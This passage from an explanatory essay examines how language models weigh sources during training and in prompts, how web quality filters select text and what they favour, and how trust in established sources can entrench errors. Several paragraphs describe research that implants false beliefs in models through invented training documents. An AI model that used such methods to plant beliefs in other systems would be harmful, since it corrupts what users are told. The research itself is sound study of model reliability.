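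In the second stage, some definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. If the model ranked sources by their records, we would expect an unknown source to fall between the reliable and unreliable ones. The researchers could not explain this result. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on aliases with the reliable tag.

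In another version of the experiment, the reliable tag marked correct definitions, and the unreliable tag wrong ones, only 95% of the time. The model internalized the reliable tag's occasional wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional correct ones, even though the training text included answers that showed which were correct. A model could therefore learn a source's mistakes because the source is usually right. And since a tag's effect depended on how well its definitions agreed with other training text, a source that agreed with a popular error would presumably have more influence on the model as a result.

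Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the result with several other language models, with questions about films and books, and with an image classifier. The effect was stronger in larger models. But all their data was artificial, and they leave testing on the kind of data real models learn from to future work. In Li and colleagues' experiment with invented newspapers, the model also came to favour sources whose other claims had support in the training text.

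Telling a model that a text is unreliable seems to be a poor substitute for a track record. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models further on documents that made a false claim and warned that it was false, but the models came to believe the claim anyway. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the gold medal in the 100 metres. When a user who could run the distance in 12 seconds asked who would win if they raced Sheeran, the models predicted that he would win "by a massive margin". Models also kept such beliefs when the documents supposedly came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Adding a correction that named the real winner helped more, but models still believed the six false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

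*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training can make a model believe some false claims deeply. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents that supported one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A model trained on documents that gave the usual temperature for baking a cake as 450°F rather than 350°F would use the wrong temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Models mostly stuck to plausible false claims even when the researchers told them to reason from first principles or had another model argue with them. Beliefs that contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were much more fragile. The documents' apparent credibility had no strong effect on belief.

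These results are hard to reconcile with the random-tag experiment if models generally weigh claims by their source. But in the random-tag experiment, the model saw thousands of cases in which one source was right and the other wrong. The warned documents and the 40,000 invented ones concentrated on particular false claims, and gave the model much less evidence that using the source would improve its predictions. A label may need to help the model predict other text before the model learns to use it.

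Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the false claim in the prompt instead of the training text. The model again used it in related tasks, but often gave it up when challenged. So we should be careful about drawing conclusions about training from experiments on prompts, which make up most of the research on how models treat named sources.

### Sources named in a prompt

Schuster and colleagues, whose conflicting tables came up earlier, ran the most thorough of these experiments. They took 373 fictional subjects and changed one detail at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of tables. For each pair, they recorded the probabilities a model gave to the two answers, first without sources and then with a source added to each table. They counted the change in probability as the model's preference for a source, so a model that found one birth date more plausible than another would not appear to trust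 its source. They also showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour an option because of its position.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having no source. Eleven of them ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The models also preferred more popular newspapers and social media accounts with more followers, although nothing in the experiment connected popularity with accuracy. Academic titles, age and gender made only a slight difference.

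A model's answers about which sources are credible are only a rough guide to which sources it follows. When the researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers matched the ranking from the table experiment in 139 of 195 comparisons, with a stronger preference, and reversed it in 38. The tables contained no evidence about which of them was correct, so the question could not be answered from them. Yet when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it a low probability.

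Repeating one account's table was enough to reverse the models' preference for the government's table, and shifted their answers by about 30 percentage points on average. Showing the same table from two different accounts shifted them by 34 points, while putting both accounts' names on a single table shifted them by only 6. The models were therefore responding mostly to the repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. Asking the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

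A real source's reputation can affect how a model judges its content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six developers on choices between news stories, research papers and online sellers. When the same content appeared under two different source names, many of the models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain names.

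Some of the models' source preferences were sensible. When recommending papers for a seminar, models chose a paper credited to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health, but only 19% of the time if it was computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. One model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown its name, but only 53% of the time when shown its handle on the social network X. Models' preferences also changed depending on whether the prompt gave a newspaper's age in years or its founding date.

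The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left-wing, centrist and right-wing coverage of the same news. Most of the larger models favoured articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models mostly chose by name, so they picked right-wing articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the imbalance worse.

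It is not clear where these preferences come from. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News, for example, had a high count and a low ranking. Two models built on the same pretrained model but trained differently afterwards had clearly different preferences, which suggests that pretraining is not the whole explanation.

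Both studies put the competing texts in the prompt, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show how a finished model reacts to a source's name, but not whether the same model, during training, learned more from a sentence on a government website than from the same sentence on a blog. A model could learn from text about newspapers that people respect them, and still pick up its facts from whichever pages repeated those facts most.

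### Training a model to use reliability labels

Developers can also train a model to use credibility labels on the documents it retrieves. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this credibility-aware generation in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They show the model every document with a label of high, medium or low credibility and let it weigh them, whereas Hwang and colleagues' system, described earlier, takes a weighted vote among sources.

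The label starts with the document's relevance to the question, goes down if the document is old, and cannot be higher than the rating of the document's source. A recent and highly relevant article from an unreliable site therefore gets a low label. The researchers found that existing models, including the ChatGPT of the time, made little use of such labels. So they built about 15,000 training examples, with explanations that referred to the labels on the way to the correct answer, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on them.

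The trained model answered 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, each accompanied by real articles and fake ones written by language models. At least half of the articles were fake. The model scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.41 for ChatGPT with the same labels and 0.23 for ChatGPT without them, about the score expected from guessing among four options. On questions where many documents were irrelevant or out of date, the trained model scored 0.83 and ChatGPT with labels scored 0.67.

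The source labels in the news test were always correct, because the researchers knew which articles were fake and rated them as unreliable. The test therefore measures whether a model follows a correct label, not whether it can judge a source for itself. A model trained to follow labels would presumably also follow a wrong one.

Training can reduce the effect of repetition too. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in their study, so that its answers after seeing a table twice matched the original model's answers after seeing it once. They trained the copy on newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. This training, combined with a prompt to consider the credibility of the sources, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.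 The method has only been shown to work on this one small model. It also preserves the model's existing preferences, good or bad, so a model that favored the wrong agency would favor it more consistently.

A better test would include cases where the model should change its answer and cases where it should not. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving a model the same question with a verified update, with a plausible but false update, and with too little evidence to decide. The testers would decide in advance which source the model should follow, and would vary a source's authority separately from how persuasively it is written. They would then count how often the model changed its answer with and without justification. In the painkiller example, the model should change its answer if the journal publishes a correction based on new data,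 but not if a hundred-and-first blog repeats that the risk has doubled.

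## What do the filters now in use favour?

A crawl covers millions of websites, and developers have no track record for most of them. The best-documented filters remove spam and adult sites by their addresses, then select from the remaining pages by their wording. If these filters favour reliable sources, they do so only because those sources tend to write in a recognizable way.

### From reference texts to a threshold

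Albalak and colleagues describe the usual procedure, called classifier-based quality filtering. In outline, the developer takes four steps:

1. Choose reference texts, a collection that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia and books.
2. Train a classifier, a small program that learns to tell the reference texts from random web pages.
3. Use the classifier to score every page in the crawl.
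4. Set a threshold and discard the pages that score below it.

The classifier has to be cheap to run on billions of pages, so it usually works with single words and short phrases. A simple version gives each phrase a weight and calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))

where *x*₁ is how often the first phrase appears on the page, *w*₁ is its weight, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until reference texts score close to 1 and random pages close to 0. The phrase "confidence interval" would probably end up with a positive weight and "click here" with a negative one.

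Suppose the blogger in the painkiller example writes that "a large study found that the drug doubles the risk of a rare heart condition". Replacing "doubles" with "slightly raises" might make the sentence true, but it would hardly change the score.

Some developers instead score text with a small language model trained on Wikipedia and discard paragraphs that it predicts badly, while others ask a large language model to rate pages. In their 2024 survey, Albalak and colleagues considered it an open question whether quality filters help at all, because the developers of several successful corpora had not used one.

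*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) partly explains how filters help. It found that classifier-based filtering works by removing poor text, not because the pages it keeps resemble the reference texts. The classifiers also picked up irrelevant features, such as text length. A filter can therefore produce a better model by removing poor text, even if it is bad at choosing between two competently written pages that disagree.

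### Choosing the reference texts

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the reference texts from the rest of the web. The developer decides what counts as good writing by choosing those texts, and the classifier applies that decision to billions of pages. The reference texts developers choose have changed a good deal since 2019.

| Corpus | What stands for quality | What the developer does with it |
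|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's web pages (2019) | Links with at least three upvotes on Reddit | Keeps the linked pages |
| GPT-3's web pages (2020) | GPT-2's web pages, two book collections and English Wikipedia | Keeps most high-scoring pages and some low-scoring ones at random |
| DCLM (2024) | Answers to instructions, many of them written by GPT-4, and explanations from a Reddit forum | Keeps pages above a threshold |
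| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | A language model's ratings of educational value | Keeps pages rated at least 3 out of 5 |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | DCLM's reference texts plus two collections of ChatGPT conversations | Discards the lowest-scoring pages and repeats the highest-scoring ones |

GPT-2's developers used no classifier, so Reddit's users in effect chose the pages in its training data. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText, an open copy of that data, supplied 75% of the documents. The ten largest domains, most of them British and American news sites, supplied about a tenth. Reddit's users were also not typical of readers in general. In 2016, 71% were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% who called themselves conservative.

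GPT-3's developers included these pages in the reference texts for their classifier, along with books and Wikipedia. Much of this material had been edited, which makes it somewhat more likely to be accurate. The reference texts for DCLM and Dolma 3 are mostly answers to questions and requests, including explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". That suits developers who want a chatbot that explains things clearly, but a clear answer can be wrong.

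FineWeb-Edu uses a classifier that copies a language model's ratings. Its developers had to write the instruction specifying which texts the model should rate highly, though they didn't have to choose reference texts.

Developers usually make such choices by training models on the filtered text and comparing test scores, so what counts as quality also depends partly on the tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how its developers chose the mix of topics for Dolma 3. They trained many tiny models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would score best. The chosen mix contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. When they changed the tests to emphasize coding or mathematics, they got a different mix.

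Test scores can also be a misleading way to judge filters. *Gaperon* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers hid questions from two popular tests in a large web corpus, then ranked all the documents with several classifiers. DCLM's classifier placed every sample from both tests in its top 5%. Some test questions have leaked onto the web, so this filter would increase their share of the training text, and part of any improvement in a model's scores could come from having trained on the questions.

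### From a threshold to repeated pages

With a single threshold, a page that barely passes counts as much as the best page in the corpus. The developers of Dolma 3 instead sorted pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, and decided how often to repeat each tier. In an example in *Olmo 3*, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and train the model on the top 5% seven times.

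The developers found that this worked better than a single threshold when good text was scarce. To choose 250 billion tokens from a trillion, a threshold would keep the top quarter, but they got better results by repeating the top 5% and filling the remaining space with single copies of other pages. So the classifier's ranking seems to carry useful information near the top, at least about what raises test scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model whose developers adopted the same scheme of twenty tiers.

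Sorting by topic first means that a page about politics competes only with other pages about politics, so a classifier that gives high scores to the vocabulary of physics won't exclude politics. But repetition increases the effect of the classifier's bias within each topic. Suppose one of the painkiller blogs is laid out as a friendly answer to the question "Is this drug bad for my heart?", while the health ministry publishes a stiff two-line notice. The blog could reach the top tier and be repeated seven times, while the notice could be dropped.

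### Rich schools, poor schools and Pulitzer Prizes

Gururangan and colleagues tested what a quality filter favours by rebuilding GPT-3's filter from its published description. They used 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as reference texts and the same amount of ordinary web text for contrast. Their copy told the two kinds of text apart 92% of the time.

They then scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Students at different schools write about many of the same things, and a school's location gives a good idea of how wealthy, educated and urban its area is. The researchers expected newspapers from richer areas to read more like professional journalism and so to score higher.

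They did score higher. In an analysis of 968 schools that considered these factors together, a school's average score rose by about 1 percentage point with each of the following:

- a 14-point rise in the share of people living in urban areas
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

Each effect is small, but they add up. By these figures, a school in an entirely urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 12 points higher than a school of the same size in an entirely rural area where 20% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. These factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between school newspapers.

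Some of the difference in scores presumably came from subject and style. Among 10,000 opinion articles, compared with those about food, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, which disadvantages people who report what they saw themselves.

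Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and its scores for 7,700 from outlets rated low. This is the most important result for source weighting. With samples this large, the test would have detected a gap of even about two percentage points in the share of articles below some score. The ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and describe whole outlets, so they are weak evidence about any single article, and people dispute such ratings. Still, a filter even moderately good at recognizing reliable news should have produced some difference.

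A news article that passes this filter is no more likely to come from a reliable outlet than it was before filtering, and the filter can't distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one that has learned to write in the same way. It can still improve accuracy by removing spam and machine-generated junk, which are probably less reliable than either group of news outlets.

The filter's scores were only weakly related to other human judgements of quality. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than fan fiction.

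Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is general-purpose, because any selection favours some people's way of writing. Some selections are still better than others. A developer who wants accurate answers about drugs has a reason to prefer medical journals to fan fiction, but no such reason to prefer an urban school's newspaper to a rural one's.

### Tests of newer filters

The filter in that study dates from 2020, and developers have since changed both the reference texts and the classifiers. Researchers have tested newer filters for their treatment of dialect and culture. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters, including ones for language, toxicity and quality, on web texts in African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans use. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove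 these texts than texts in the English associated with white Americans.

They also estimated that African American Language made up 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a share about 200 times smaller.

These figures depend on a program that estimates a text's dialect and makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample from another corpus, they found recognizable features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the texts that the program had rated at least 80% likely to contain it. Many of the wrongly labelled texts were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a good filter should remove. Deas and colleagues used the same 80% cut-off to pick web texts for their comparison, so some of the apparent bias may be filters correctly removing junk. FineWeb-Edu's very low figure is harder to dismiss, though it partly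 reflects a deliberate focus on educational pages.

The language of a classifier's training examples can also matter. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes using a FineWeb-Edu-style classifier on other languages. When the classifier was trained only on English examples, 8-billion-parameter models trained on the text it selected did worse on a test of cultural knowledge, although smaller models did not. A classifier trained on several languages avoided the problem. Developers who test only small models could miss this kind of harm.

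None of this shows whether a newer filter would do better than GPT-3's at recognizing reliable news. The Allen Institute has published Dolma 3's classifier, so a researcher could easily test this by running the classifier on the same two groups of news articles. A fair test would also need articles that somebody had checked individually.

### Do filters make training text lean left?

If filters favour the writing of educated, urban people, they might also favour those people's politics. Gururangan and colleagues found that school newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher, though this was before they controlled for other differences between the schools. There is also good evidence that training corpora lean left.

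In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to label samples of between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each of four pretraining corpora. On average, the models labelled 5.4% of documents as left- or right-leaning and the rest as neutral. There were 1.66 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Dolmino 3, 1.77 in Dolma 3, 2.27 in RefinedWeb and 2.55 in the Pile. The ratios were higher, at 6.28 and 4.46, in the text used for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns from example conversations and preferred answers. However, a smaller share of those documents was political.

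The ratio does not consistently rise with heavier filtering, as it should if quality filters were the main cause. Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered corpus that Olmo 3's developers used after Dolma 3, has a slightly lower ratio than Dolma 3. RefinedWeb, whose developers used no quality filter, has a higher ratio than Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and other curation have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political content. They also found that the corpora differed in how strongly they leaned on some issues, such as foreign and economic policy.

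The comparison between Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 is weaker than it looks, because the two corpora differ in more than filtering. According to *Olmo 3*, filtered pages from Common Crawl make up only 22.5% of Dolmino 3. Language models generated much of the rest, including question-and-answer pairs based on Reddit and Wikipedia. Ceron and colleagues left out the mathematics and code, but the remaining text was still of a different kind. The difference is also reversed in the corpora for the previous model, OLMo 2, where the ratio, by their counts, was about 2.75 in the main corpus and 3.12 in the more filtered one.

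These results give little support to the idea that filters cause the imbalance, but they don't rule it out. A better test would apply one filter to a single crawl and compare the ratio among the pages it keeps with the ratio among those it discards.

The labels are uncertain. On news articles that people had labelled, the two language models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger than reported. They also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. That error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, since the models labelled only about 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But if they mislabelled 1% of its neutral pages, about a sixth of that 6% would be errors. The models' instructions also defined left and right largely by the positions of American parties, a definition that fits poorly with politics elsewhere.

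Ceron and colleagues counted pages from 94 popular American news outlets in the three corpora they could check. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of these pages. However, 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning, so the share would be 79% even in a corpus that drew equally on all of them.

They also compared the views in the training text with those that models express. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection, they took the number of documents supporting a policy, subtracted the number opposing it, and divided the result by the sum of the two. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1. They then asked the models to respond to 239 political statements, collecting 2,160 answers to each to allow for differences in wording and chance.

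Across the eight issues, the scores for documents and models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. We would expect this if models got their politics from their training text. But the four pretraining corpora also correlated with each other, at 0.96 on average, so a model's views would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well. Eight issues are also very few data points. Even if the training text does cause a model's political leanings, we would still not know whether the left-leaning or the right-leaning pages are more accurate.

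### What the crawlers never collect

Filters can only choose from the pages a crawler has collected. Many websites turn away AI crawlers with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers may visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Among sites with this file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In snapshots from September 2023 to May 2025, reputable sites steadily added restrictions, while the rate among misinformation sites stayed below 10%.

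Suppose both groups publish the same amount of text and every site with a restriction blocks the crawler in question. The crawler would collect 40% of the reputable text and about 91% of the misinformation, so the corpus would contain about 2.3 times as much misinformation as reputable text. A filter that scores both groups alike, as GPT-3's apparently did, would not correct this imbalance.

These figures measure what sites permit, not what corpora contain, and the real effect on the mix of sources is probably smaller. A site that bars one AI crawler may admit another, and some crawlers ignore the file, although some sites in both groups also block crawlers by technical means. Older text is less affected, and Dolma 3 draws on 104 snapshots of the web up to the end of 2024, many of which must predate the restrictions. Other sites also quote and summarize reputable reporting. The gap is probably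 largest in coverage of recent events, for which developers have no older snapshots.

Scientific papers can go missing in a similar way. The crawler that collected academic papers for Dolma 3 obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. If the journal in the painkiller example charges for access, its article might be absent from the corpus while all hundred blog pages are included. No quality filter could then favour the journal, however good the filter's reference texts were. The developer would have to get the article another way, such as by paying for it.

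### Letting some low-scoring pages through

Keeping some low-scoring pages at random, as GPT-3's developers did, partly offsets a filter's bias towards a narrow range of writing. Albalak and colleagues explain that reference texts are unlikely to include every kind of good writing, so a strict threshold would remove some good pages simply because they are unusual.

For each page, GPT-3's developers drew a random number from a distribution in which small numbers are common and large ones rare. They kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus its score. With the standard software function for this distribution, the chance of keeping a page with score *s* is

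(2 − *s*)^−α

where α controls how strict the filter is. The developers chose α so that the scores of the pages they kept would resemble those of GPT-2's web pages. If α were 3, for example, a page with a score of 0.9 would have a 75% chance of getting in, and a page with a score of 0.1 would have a 15% chance. Under a threshold of 0.5, those chances would be 100% and zero.

Random inclusion keeps some text from every group that the filter marks down, so a model can still learn something about how those people write and what they know. It also lets developers check their filter by reading a sample of the low-scoring pages that a strict threshold would have removed. Gururangan and colleagues mention another reason for caution about strict thresholds, a 2021 finding that applying GPT-3's filter aggressively made models worse at later tasks.

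But a page that gets in this way is no more likely to be accurate than the low-scoring pages that are left out. Suppose a county naturalists' club publishes flowering dates in plain notes that score 0.1. With α at 3, the filter would admit about one in seven of the club's pages and the same share of spam pages with that score. To keep all of the club's pages and none of the spam, the developer would need to know that the club's dates are usually right, which no one can tell from the wording of its notes.

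## Can trust in established sources entrench errors and narrow views?

A developer who can't tell from the naturalists' notes whether the flowering dates are right could check them against other sources. This works badly if the other sources share a mistake. Scoring sources by agreement can then cause entrenchment, in which an accepted view gains weight because people accept it and so becomes harder to correct. Critics also worry about homogenization, a fall in the range of claims, perspectives or styles that models produce. A model can have either problem without the other, since it could repeat one entrenched error in many different ways or give everyone the same correct answer.

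### How agreement rewards a shared error

Suppose sources A, B and C answer ten yes-or-no questions. A and B get the same three wrong, and C gets all ten right. A developer who doesn't know the answers scores each source by how often it agrees with the majority.

| Source | Answers that match the majority | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 10 |

Some truth-discovery algorithms can give the most accurate source the lowest score, because they penalize it each time it corrects the others. They are open to this failure because, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes, they assume that sources work independently.

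Suppose the developer uses these scores in Bayes' rule, and cautiously treats a perfect score as 95% reliability. On each disputed question, A and B together multiply the odds of the wrong answer by 19 × 19, or 361. A source with C's score multiplies the odds of the right answer by only 7/3. If more sources like C appear, each will also score 7, and seven of them will be needed to outweigh A and B, whereas three would be enough if every source had an equal vote.

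The developer could fix this fairly easily. The sources disagree on only three questions, and checking those against outside evidence would reverse the ranking. But if C had made the same mistakes as A and B, the developer would have no disagreement to investigate.

### When a model's output becomes evidence

A model trained with these weights would probably give A and B's answers to all ten questions. If a website publishes the model's answers and the next crawl collects them, the website will also score 10. Correcting the error will then take eleven sources like C rather than seven, even though nobody has looked into the questions again. Every further page that repeats the model's answers raises that number by three or four.

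Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* when a loop like this would entrench a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI learns from many users' opinions and advises all of them, while each user keeps gathering some evidence independently. Users treat the AI's advice as new evidence even though it partly reflects what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

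The outcome depends on the quantity

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

where *N* − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 for either kind of trust means treating the other's opinion as equal to one's own. If the whole quantity is below 1, the group converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the double-counted evidence grows exponentially while the fresh evidence grows only steadily, and the group becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 users, this happens if both kinds of trust are just over a tenth.

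That low figure depends on the model's assumption that nobody ever notices the double-counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each opinion less as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against the loop. They also found that the variety of concepts in real users' messages dropped suddenly and lastingly after new GPT versions came out, though it rose in some cases. The drops fit their hypothesis, but another explanation may be that people started using the new versions for different tasks.

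Source weighting could weaken or strengthen the loop. It lowers λ₁ if the developer recognizes text that repeats a model's output and gives it less weight, but raises λ₁ if the developer gives extra weight to pages that journalists and officials used the model to write.

Uncommon claims can also disappear by chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times, never getting a 2, and then reweighting the die to match the results. The new die can never land on 2. The chance of missing the 2 in ten rolls is about one in six. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the general formula. If a word makes up a share *p* of a corpus and a model generates *M* words from it, the chance that the word is missing from the new text is (1 − *p*)^*M*. A word that makes up a thousandth of the corpus has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of a thousand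 words. If the new text completely replaces the old, the missing word is lost permanently.

In practice, developers can keep their old text. Riis also shows that the outcome depends on what people select for publication. If everything that simple text generators produce is published, the corpus loses the patterns that need a longer memory than theirs. Such patterns can survive if people select text for correctness or quality. Riis's proofs cover programs that predict each word from the few words before it, so they don't show how fast this loss would happen with modern models. They do suggest that it matters whether sources are weighted for being right or merely for agreeing with the existing corpus. Tests can distinguish the two in code and mathematics, but Riis warns that selection in ordinary prose may reinforce what editors and readers already favour.

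### Ulcers and airborne COVID-19

Doctors once blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and most thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. *The Discovery of The Bacterium Behind 5% of All Cancers*, an interview with the Australian doctor Barry Marshall, calls the belief in a sterile stomach an "ironclad medical dogma". In the early 1980s, Marshall and his fellow Australian doctor Robin Warren reported finding bacteria in the stomachs of patients with gastritis and ulcers. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers.

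The World Health Organization (WHO) changed its position on COVID-19 much faster. In March 2020 it announced on Twitter that the disease was not airborne. That July, the scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. The WHO then said it could not rule this out in crowded indoor spaces, and by the end of 2021 its website described the disease as airborne.

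Language models like today's did not exist in 1984, so we can only estimate what one trained to favour official bodies and textbooks would have learned.

| Date | What leading institutions held | Likely answer from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Acid and stress cause ulcers | Acid and stress |
| 1984 | Mostly the same, though *The Lancet* had published Warren and Marshall's findings | Acid and stress, perhaps with a mention of a new theory |
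| Late 1994 | An expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health had recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients | Bacteria cause most ulcers |
| March 2020 | COVID-19 is not airborne | Not airborne |
| Late July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible in some indoor spaces | Mainly droplets, but airborne spread is possible |
| End of 2021 | COVID-19 spreads through the air | Airborne |

By this estimate, the model would have been wrong about ulcers for about ten years after the main findings appeared, and too doubtful about airborne spread for more than a year after the scientists' appeal. A model without source weights would probably have made the same mistake about ulcers in 1960, because most writing about them repeated what doctors believed. It might have taken longer to correct the mistake after 1994, because decades of older text would have outnumbered the new advice. Favouring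 institutions can therefore delay a correction until the institutions accept it. After that, it can speed up the correction, provided the model favours their latest statements over their old ones.

The result also depends on which established sources the developer favours. Both groups of dissenters published in respected medical journals. A rule that favoured journals over health agencies would have given their papers more weight, although most journal articles on ulcers at the time supported the old view.

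### Judging a rule over all cases

These two cases are famous because the dissenters were right. People who claimed in 2020 that 5G masts spread COVID-19, or that drinking bleach would cure it, were also disputing the experts. A defender of source weighting can reply that most dissent from expert consensus is wrong, so we should judge a weighting rule by its results across all disputes, not only those in which the dissenters later won a Nobel Prize.

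Suppose dissenters dispute the experts on 1,000 questions, and the experts are right about 950 of them. A model that always follows the experts answers 950 correctly. Another model follows the dissenters in 30 of the 50 cases where they are right, but also in 60 cases where they are wrong. That model would have been right about ulcers in 1984, but it answers only 920 of the 1,000 questions correctly.

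These numbers are invented, and no one has a count of all disputes with experts. But the reply has some theoretical support. Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, used a mathematical model to show that conformity makes people more reliable in some contexts. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) explains that this is because going along with others can be a rough way of pooling their independent evidence. As with A and B, the benefit shrinks if the others got their views from each other.

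The reply is a convincing argument against siding with dissenters in general, but a weaker one for removing them from the training text. If dissenters are right 5% of the time, the model should give their claims a probability of about 5%, rather than zero, and raise it if new evidence supports them. In July 2020, a model could have told someone that the WHO considered droplets the main route of COVID-19 transmission, that 239 scientists thought it was underestimating airborne spread, and that opening a window was an easy precaution. This would have been good advice whichever side turned out to be right.

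We should also consider how much harm each mistake does. Following the WHO's guidance on ventilation in 2020 probably did more harm than getting an obscure date wrong, so someone who only counts correct answers could overlook a serious failure.

### How varied are models' answers?

A model's answers can be correct but narrow. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked several leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They received only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When they asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list appeared in the responses, and Einstein appeared most often. This repetition hardly matters to someone who needs one proof, but it could matter if millions of students all see the same one.

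In the largest study of the range of models' factual claims, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models on 155 topics, including ones specific to 12 countries. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and grouped together the claims with the same meaning. They then calculated

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

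where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. Four equally common claims give a diversity, *D*, of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, *D* is only about 1.2.

Wright and colleagues looked for signs of "knowledge collapse", the economist Andrew Peterson's term for a gradual narrowing of the information people can reach as they come to rely on AI. They found that diversity had risen in most model families since late 2022, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. But every model was less diverse than a baseline of up to 40 Google search results per topic. The baseline averaged 3,110 on the diversity measure, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model tested. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers captured a smaller share of the claims available through search than of the models' claims.

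Letting models retrieve web pages added about 657 to an average diversity score (*D*) of 940. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones. But *D* counts false claims as well as true ones, so smaller models may have scored higher partly because they made more mistakes.

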